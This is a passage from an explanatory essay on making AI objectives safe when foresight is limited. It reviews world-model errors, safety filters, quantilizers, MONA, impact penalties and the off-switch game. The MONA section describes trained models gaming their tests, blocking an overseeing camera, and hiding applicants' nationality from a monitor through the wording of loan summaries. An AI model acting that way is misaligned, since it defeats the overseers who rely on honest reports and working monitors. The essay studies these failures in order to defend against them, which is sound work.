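People might expect an agent to notice a wrong model when events contradict it. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use a theory from economics to explain why this may not happen. They call a model *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the real dynamics. Let Q(·|a) be the real probabilities of the results of action a, and let Q_θ(·|a) be the model's probabilities with parameters θ. An agent that follows policy π will settle on the θ with the smallest

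Σₐ π(a) · KL(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a))

Each action's error counts in proportion to how often the agent takes that action. Errors about actions it never takes have no weight.

Suppose the hospital robot has a near miss on 10% of trips at full speed and 1% at walking pace, but its model assumes that speed makes no difference. After many fast trips, the robot estimates the rate at 10%, which is correct for full speed. It predicts that slowing down would take 2 minutes longer and prevent no near misses, so it keeps driving fast and collecting data that fit its belief. Xu and colleagues call an action a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* when it produces data that support choosing it again in this way.

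Raising the penalty for a near miss doesn't make the robot slow down if its model is wrong. With a correct model, it would slow down once the penalty exceeded about 22 minutes (2 / 0.09), but with the wrong model, even a penalty of 1,000 minutes applies equally to both speeds, so full speed still looks better. Similarly, a chatbot whose model can't distinguish a user's approval from a correct answer might keep flattering people however heavily developers penalised disapproval.

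Xu and colleagues prove that a wrong world model can make flattery and deception stable, and that under some rewards an agent will instead alternate between good and bad behaviour. In experiments with six families of language models, they found safe behaviour only within limited ranges of reward, as their theory predicts. They conclude that developers should change what an agent can believe as well as what it is rewarded for.

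This evidence does not fully support the paper's claim that such failures are "structural necessities". The theorems apply to an agent that has a particular false model and chooses the best action according to it. A language model could behave the same way in an experiment for other reasons, such as habits it learned in training. The proposed remedy also depends on someone recognising what the model leaves out. Giving the robot's model a separate rate for each speed would help if the robot sometimes drove slowly, but an engineer would first have to realise that the model needed to distinguish between speeds.

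### Penalising uncertainty

A common defence is to make the agent avoid plans whose results it can't predict well. Developers train several world models on the same data, and where data are scarce, the models tend to disagree. The planner then maximises

predicted reward − λ · disagreement

where λ sets how much it avoids uncertainty. MOPO, one of the defences in Wang and colleagues' survey, applies a penalty of this form to a policy that trains inside a learned model. In the hospital example, if five models put the risk in the side corridor at anything from 0.05% to 4%, a sufficiently large λ would keep the robot out. If λ is too large, it will refuse any route that it hasn't taken many times.

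The models can also agree and all be wrong. Five models that have learned only from dry floors may all predict a risk of about 0.1%. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) therefore measure the errors that a model actually makes while a robot is moving. Their method adjusts a safety filter, which hands control to a cautious backup policy when danger is too close:

1. The world model predicts the robot's next internal state, which is a compact summary of what its camera will show.
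2. When the next image arrives, the method measures the distance between the predicted state and the observed one.
3. From the record of these distances, it works out a radius that would have covered most of the recent errors, for example 90% of them.
4. It considers all the states within that radius of the next prediction and uses the safety score of the worst one.
5. If that score is too low, the backup policy takes over.

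While the model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. The target for the share of errors outside the radius is α, and after each step the method updates its working value of this share:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error fell outside the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ is now the speed of adjustment. With a target of 10% and λ = 0.05, one miss lowers the working value from 10% to 5.5%, so the next radius has to cover 94.5% of past errors. The radius has a maximum, because states very far from the prediction may be physically meaningless, and allowing for them would stop the robot from moving.

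Cao and Bansal tested the filter on a simulated car. The world model had learned from 1,500 drives, none of which included the slippery patch used in the test. On that patch, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as expected. With earlier safety filters, the car hit an obstacle. One relied on disagreement between models, which stayed low even on the slippery patch. Another checked whether its safety estimates were consistent with the world model's predictions, which were wrong in the same way. The new filter registered larger errors as soon as the car reached the patch, and the car steered away in time. Cao and Bansal also report significantly fewer failures than with earlier filters in tests with a robot arm and on physical hardware, with no drop in completed tasks.

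They prove a limit on how often the model's error exceeds the radius, but not on collisions, since a single miss at the wrong moment is enough to cause one. The limit is also loose for short trips. With the figures above, it includes an allowance of 19 percentage points over 100 steps and 1.9 over 1,000. The proof also assumes that the trip resembles the ones engineers used to set the maximum radius, which may not be true if the floor has become slippery.

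The method reacts to errors after they appear, so it suits hazards that give some warning. It would not help the robot that believes speed makes no difference, because that robot's predictions keep coming true. LeCun's slides recommend adjusting the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome, but this would miss the robot's mistake for the same reason. Testing the model's predictions about actions the robot normally avoids could reveal the mistake, but trying those actions could be dangerous.

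### When the predictions are right

An accurate world model doesn't help an agent that ignores it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that process images and text, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, pushing boxes in a puzzle game, finding a location and moving objects with a robot arm. At each step, the agent could act or first try an action in a simulator.

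For these tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate, and agents that failed to benefit did so because of how they used it. Most models, though not the GPT-5 family, did worse on average when the simulator was available. Across these tasks and a set of questions about images, some models consulted a simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, agents misused about 15% of the predictions, and performance fell by up to 5%. Some agents imagined only one possible future, and others overrode a correct simulation with their own confident reasoning.

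The Llama models used the simulator most but gained little from it. Among the GPT models, the larger ones used it less often. Telling agents to simulate every action before taking it didn't reliably help, which suggests that part of the difficulty is interpreting the predictions, not just requesting them.

LeCun's design avoids the first problem because the planner has to query its world model, and an optimisation procedure then compares the results. The study is therefore evidence that adding a simulator to an existing language model is not enough to make it act with foresight. Developers have since released much stronger models, and the GPT-5 result suggests that more capable agents may use simulations better.

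### Which links have been tested

Prediction accuracy is a poor measure of safety, because an accurate model can still lead to bad decisions and an inaccurate one may do little harm. Wang and colleagues' survey of 163 works divides the path from data to consequences into six stages: observations, the agent's estimate of the current state, predictions, planning, action, and learning from the results. An error can pass through several stages. In one of the survey's hypothetical examples, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, so its model predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out the action leaves too little time to stop.

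The survey identifies representative tests for all six stages, but tests of the first three often cover observations, state and prediction together. Such a test can show that a system fails but not where the error began. A developer who sees the robot hit the hidden obstacle might try to improve its predictions even though the fault was in its memory.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish results about a model, a plan, an agent's behaviour and real operation. Shi and colleagues connected the model to the plan by tracing how a distortion in the model's probabilities affected the robot's decisions. Qian and colleagues measured behaviour, using predictions known to be correct. Cao and Bansal traced effects the furthest, from prediction errors to collisions, and included tests on physical robots. These studies provide the least support for the link to real operation, since none of them followed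 a planning agent in everyday use. Establishing that link for the hospital robot would take many months of records of its prediction errors and near misses, including on days when the floors were wet.

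## Can safe objectives be written with less foresight?

Most of the methods so far require a person or a machine to predict consequences better. The opposite approach is to assume that many forecasts will stay poor, and to look for objectives whose safety depends on them as little as possible. One good reason to do this is that a more capable system can bring about more outcomes that its designer never considered, so her forecasts cover a smaller share of what might happen while the possible harm grows. Better world models may not solve this problem, because a planner tends to select plans that its model overrates, and no proof can reveal what a model leaves out.

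### The argument from cluelessness

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about human conduct. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued against the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, unaware that Adolf Hitler will be among her descendants. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, the argument is that acts affecting which people will exist plausibly have massive and inscrutable effects, and that even trivial acts often lead to such acts. The foreseeable consequences of an act are then only a tiny part of the total.

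In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves explains how a trivial act can have large consequences. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That delay can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is an effect of the help. These effects don't fade, because the number of changed lives grows with each generation. They don't cancel out either. If each of a million effects adds or removes one unit of value at random, the total will be about 800 units from zero on average. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better total consequences than another.

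People can still choose by expected value when they can't foresee the distant effects of their actions. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her alone does. Greaves argues that a rational person gives the two stories equal probability. The stories then cancel out when the person compares expected values, so the foreseeable benefit to the old lady determines which choice is better.

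This reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should treat possibilities as equally likely when their evidence favours none of them. Without limits, the principle leads to contradictions. Someone waiting to see a book's cover could give red a probability of one half by considering "red" and "not red", or one tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves accepts that nobody has worked out exactly where the principle applies, but thinks it clearly applies to stories that mirror each other. Mason (2004) argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* that practical reasoning of any kind would collapse without it.

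Greaves identifies a harder problem, *complex cluelessness*, where people have real reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions. For example, charity evaluators recommend insecticide-treated bednets because the nets prevent children from dying of malaria. Saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The arguments don't mirror each other, so nobody can assume that they cancel. Greaves suggests that someone facing such a decision may need a set of probability functions, with different acts being best under different functions. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would mean the problem affects more decisions.

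In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) adds that people have not even thought of many of the consequences that matter. He concludes that nobody can justify preferring one act to another by their total effects on everyone. In his view, rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who have no idea what their acts will lead to over millennia.

In August 2026 an online forum held a competition for critiques of this argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that it drew 76 essays and that the three judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni, said none had significantly changed their minds. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that a person with a set of probability functions can still rule out some actions, because a random mixture of other actions has a higher expected value under every function in the set. One judge replied that an action that passes this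 test may still look terrible under many of the functions.

Applied to an AI system's objective, the argument supports a narrower conclusion than DiGiovanni's. A hospital's managers are responsible for their patients over some years and know a good deal about what happens to patients in that time. Cluelessness gives them a reason not to ask a scheduler to maximise the good of the whole future, but a much weaker reason to ignore what will happen to the people it turns away.

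### Rules of conduct

An action-based objective can put DiGiovanni's point about rules into practice. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control" (THE Journal, September 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

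A designer has much less to predict if the system prefers failing a task to working around an obstacle. She only has to predict what happens if the task stays undone, rather than what each possible workaround would cause. The result of leaving a task undone is usually easy to predict and often harmless. In Anthropic's security tests, a system that gave up when it met evidence of a real company would have failed the exercise without breaking into anything. But the designer still has to know which tasks are safe to abandon, because if the controller of a vaccine cold room stops whenever it meets an obstacle, the vaccines spoil.

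In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), Mogensen and MacAskill argue that cluelessness is a worse problem for people who believe in rules against causing harm than for consequentialists. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, standard versions of these views hold that causing a harm is worse than allowing one, but causing a benefit is no better than allowing one. Suppose that a woman's trip to the shops will eventually cause one large harm and one equally large benefit, and that harms count double when she causes them. The trip then scores −2 + 1 = −1. If she stays at home and the same harm and benefit happen without her, the score is −1 + 1 = 0. By this reasoning she should move as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill consider this conclusion absurd, and suggest that the best way out is to accept a demanding duty to improve the long-run future.

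A rule that forbade an AI system from causing harm by any route, however indirect, would forbid almost everything. Workable rules name particular acts, such as deleting files that have no backup, or cover only harm that the system could foresee. Both kinds depend on prediction, since whoever writes a list of forbidden acts must have predicted which ones tend to do damage, and a system told to avoid foreseeable harm has to predict that harm when it acts.

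Even a sensible rule can have effects that its author didn't foresee. A rule to offer every referred patient an appointment, in order of clinical urgency, would have stopped the hospital scheduler from turning people away. But if the hospital has 100 appointments and receives 100 urgent referrals every week, a scheduler that follows this rule will never book a routine patient. The managers can avoid this by reserving some appointments for routine patients, but only if they predict the backlog or notice it in time.

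### Sampling from ordinary actions

A system can also stay close to familiar conduct by choosing only among actions people already take, as Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed in *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, γ, which assigns each action a probability, such as how often competent people take it. It ranks the actions by expected proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to γ. Like the system in Marklund and colleagues' theorem on limited optimisation, it improves on a starting point without pursuing the proxy to the extreme.

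No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Any kind of harm therefore has a limit:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm under γ

Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary scheduling plans would be disastrous, and q is 10%. The chance of a disastrous choice is then at most one in 1,000. This bound holds however badly the system predicts and whatever the proxy leaves out, because the proof uses only the probabilities of the actions. To apply the bound, the designer needs to know how often ordinary plans are disastrous, which she can learn from experience.

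The protection is weak if bad behaviour is common. Suppose 5% of real hospitals' plans quietly discourage complex cases, and these plans produce the shortest waits. All of them would be in the top 10%, so the quantilizer would choose one of them half the time. Risk also builds up over many decisions. If each decision has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent decisions is 63%, compared with about 10% for ordinary planning. Because γ describes what people already do, a quantilizer is also unlikely to find a solution nobody has tried.

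### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep a system's learned strategies within what people understand while still allowing it to exceed human performance. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected rewards from all later steps

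The system can therefore learn to do something now because it will pay off later, whether or not anyone understands why. MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement. Training favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An overseer might approve of drawing up a staffing plan because she can see how it would help next month. A step whose only use is to prepare a trick that she wouldn't recognise gains no approval, and the later reward for the trick never counts in its favour.

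Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this with ordinary training on three tasks. The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. The third was a small grid world with longer sequences of moves.

| Task | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write a program that passes them | Correct but trivial tests, and programs that passed without solving the problem | Lower scores in training, but much better programs according to separate, high-quality tests |
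| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hid the nationality in their wording | Decisions about as good as possible without knowing the nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera with one box, then scored with both | Pushed in one box |

The loan experiment shows how a system can evade a monitor. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A second model, the monitor, penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model with ordinary training hardly ever triggered a penalty, yet it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the summary described the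 same finances more doubtfully. The monitor's penalties made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it.

The overseer's judgement didn't have to be good. In the programming task, the overseer judged only whether each test was valid and correct, not whether the tests covered the whole problem. In the grid world, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's estimates. Large errors made the fully myopic system less reliable, but letting it look a few steps ahead restored strong performance without bringing back the camera trick. These tasks are small and artificial, and the researchers had to tell the model to program badly to leave room for training to improve it. The results are still direct evidence that rough foresight can be enough.

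MONA also conflicts with hindsight feedback. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the decision-maker read each summary, and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the hack returned. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual results. Liang and colleagues' method instead shows raters a simulated result before they judge.

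Each method guards against a different failure. Hindsight feedback can correct for a customer's false belief that a television has 8K resolution. MONA would not help her, because a system can win immediate approval with a false claim in a single reply. But hindsight feedback rewards a system for whatever produces a good-looking result, including one it arranged over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues think that foresight feedback, combined with other methods for catching single-step deception, will be safer for systems far more capable than people. Developers can also shorten the steps until people can judge each one.

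MONA's main drawback is that systems can miss good strategies that their overseers don't recognize. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could usually notice and correct.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could try to see further ahead by asking a research team or a prediction market to judge each step. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it existed. A more accurate forecast would make the objective less safe here, because the traders are predicting the proxy reward rather than what the overseer wants.

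### Keeping options open

MONA relies on an overseer who looks at every action. *Attainable utility preservation* instead penalises the system for changing what it would be able to achieve. The idea is that breaking a machine or trapping a box in a corner makes many goals harder to reach, so a designer can discourage such damage without listing it. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the reward as

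R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the task reward, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The system also has n auxiliary goals, which can be unrelated to the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the system could do at auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

For example, a hospital robot can push through a stack of equipment for a reward of 2, or go round it for a reward of 1. Suppose λ is 0.5, and that if the robot waits, it could score 10 on one auxiliary goal and 6 on another. Breaking the equipment would lower these scores to 7 and 2, so the penalty is 0.25 × (3 + 4) = 1.75, which reduces the reward to 0.25. Going round would only lower the second score, to 5.8, so the penalty is 0.05 and the reward is 0.95. The robot therefore goes round. The formula also penalises increases in the auxiliary scores, which discourages a system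 from gathering power or resources that its task doesn't require.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to fixed rules. The system earned points for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Green cells did not affect the reward, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the system disturbed them.

| Task | Side effects, compared with ordinary training | Reward, compared with ordinary training |
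|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, many green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The system had a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from views of the game recorded during random exploration. The network was given no information that the green cells should be preserved. Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary goal is enough because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to reach. When λ was five times the default, the system became more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving altogether, similar to the inaction that follows from the paralysis argument.

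The designer no longer has to predict side effects, but the system has to predict its own future abilities. The system spent a million steps learning to estimate Q before the penalty took effect, and errors in those estimates would distort the penalty. The method also measures harm by changes in what the system can do, which may differ from what people lose. If patients whom the hospital turns away disappear from its records, the scheduler may be able to achieve its auxiliary goals as well as before, and the penalty would then be close to zero. A designer could add patients' health to the auxiliary goals, but only if she already suspected it was at risk.

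### Objectives that stay open to revision

Designers could also avoid fixing the objective before they know what situations the system will face. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Russell's proposal for uncertain machines as a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the robot has to learn it from her actions. She often does better by teaching the robot than by just doing the task. For instance, she might walk to two storerooms to show the robot that both matter, though one trip would have met her own needs.

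A related model, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), shows why such a robot might let a person stop it. Suppose the robot gives its plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks her first, and she allows only good plans, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot gains by asking.

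This incentive depends on the person's foresight, because she has to judge the plan before its results are known. If she misjudges good and bad plans equally often, with probability e, asking her is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e. When e is one third, this equals 4, which is no more than the robot would get without asking. A robot that is certain its plan is good has no reason to ask.

Marklund and colleagues suggest *continual preference learning*, in which the proxy reward keeps changing as the system works. In their simplified case, an objective fixed in advance needed about 2.3 million bits, but a designer who could wait until she knew which outcomes were attainable would need only about 2.33 bits. They present continual preference learning as a candidate remedy and have not tested it, and they leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

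Economists have long studied contracts that nobody can write out in full. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare a reward function to an employment contract. Neither can cover every situation, because people can't foresee them all or describe them precisely enough to enforce. Suppose a contract pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and one day someone leaves a vase in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Courts and shared norms fill the gap with terms that everybody takes for granted. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has no such background, so it may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that developers need to give AI systems something that fills the gaps in their reward functions in the same way.

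Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest, and a fixed wage may work better. Likewise, a hospital that can't measure the health of patients who have left its waiting list might do better not to reward a scheduler strongly for short waits.

Shared norms reduce the need for foresight because they summarise what earlier generations learned from their mistakes. They help less with actions that nobody has taken before. Courts also usually act after a breach, and although they can order someone to pay for a broken vase, no payment would undo a catastrophe. Continual learning has the same weakness. It can replace foresight only when the first error is small enough to survive and correct, and somebody has to predict which errors will be that small.

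### Familiar actions and unfamiliar ones

These methods still require prediction, but the predictions are easier. A rule's author predicts what following it will lead to, and an overseer's approval is by definition a prediction. To approve an evening clinic, though, an overseer only needs to know roughly how evening clinics turn out, whereas someone writing a safe outcome-based objective for a very capable system has to know which of all the outcomes the system could reach would score well but do harm.

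DiGiovanni's test for trusting such judgements is whether people have a deep understanding of how an action produces its effects and a record of success in similar cases. He uses it to answer the objection that his argument would make people clueless about everything, since everyday decisions also involve unforeseen possibilities. Evening clinics pass the test because many hospitals have run them and the results appear within months, but a plan to reorganise a whole country's health service around a new kind of AI fails it.

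A system with an outcome-based objective will carry out a plan that nobody foresaw if the plan scores highly. If plans need an overseer's approval, she can refuse one she doesn't understand, and usually loses only its benefit. Her forecasts can therefore be much poorer before they lead to disaster, provided she recognises what she doesn't understand and can refuse safely.

An overseer's familiarity with an action can mislead her when an AI system changes how often people take it. Hospitals occasionally refer complex cases to a neighbour, and an experienced overseer would approve each referral. But if every hospital in a region uses the same AI scheduler, and each sends its complex cases to the next, patients may be sent from hospital to hospital without treatment. Every referral would follow the rules and look reasonable to the person who approved it. To foresee the harm, somebody would need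 a model of the whole region.
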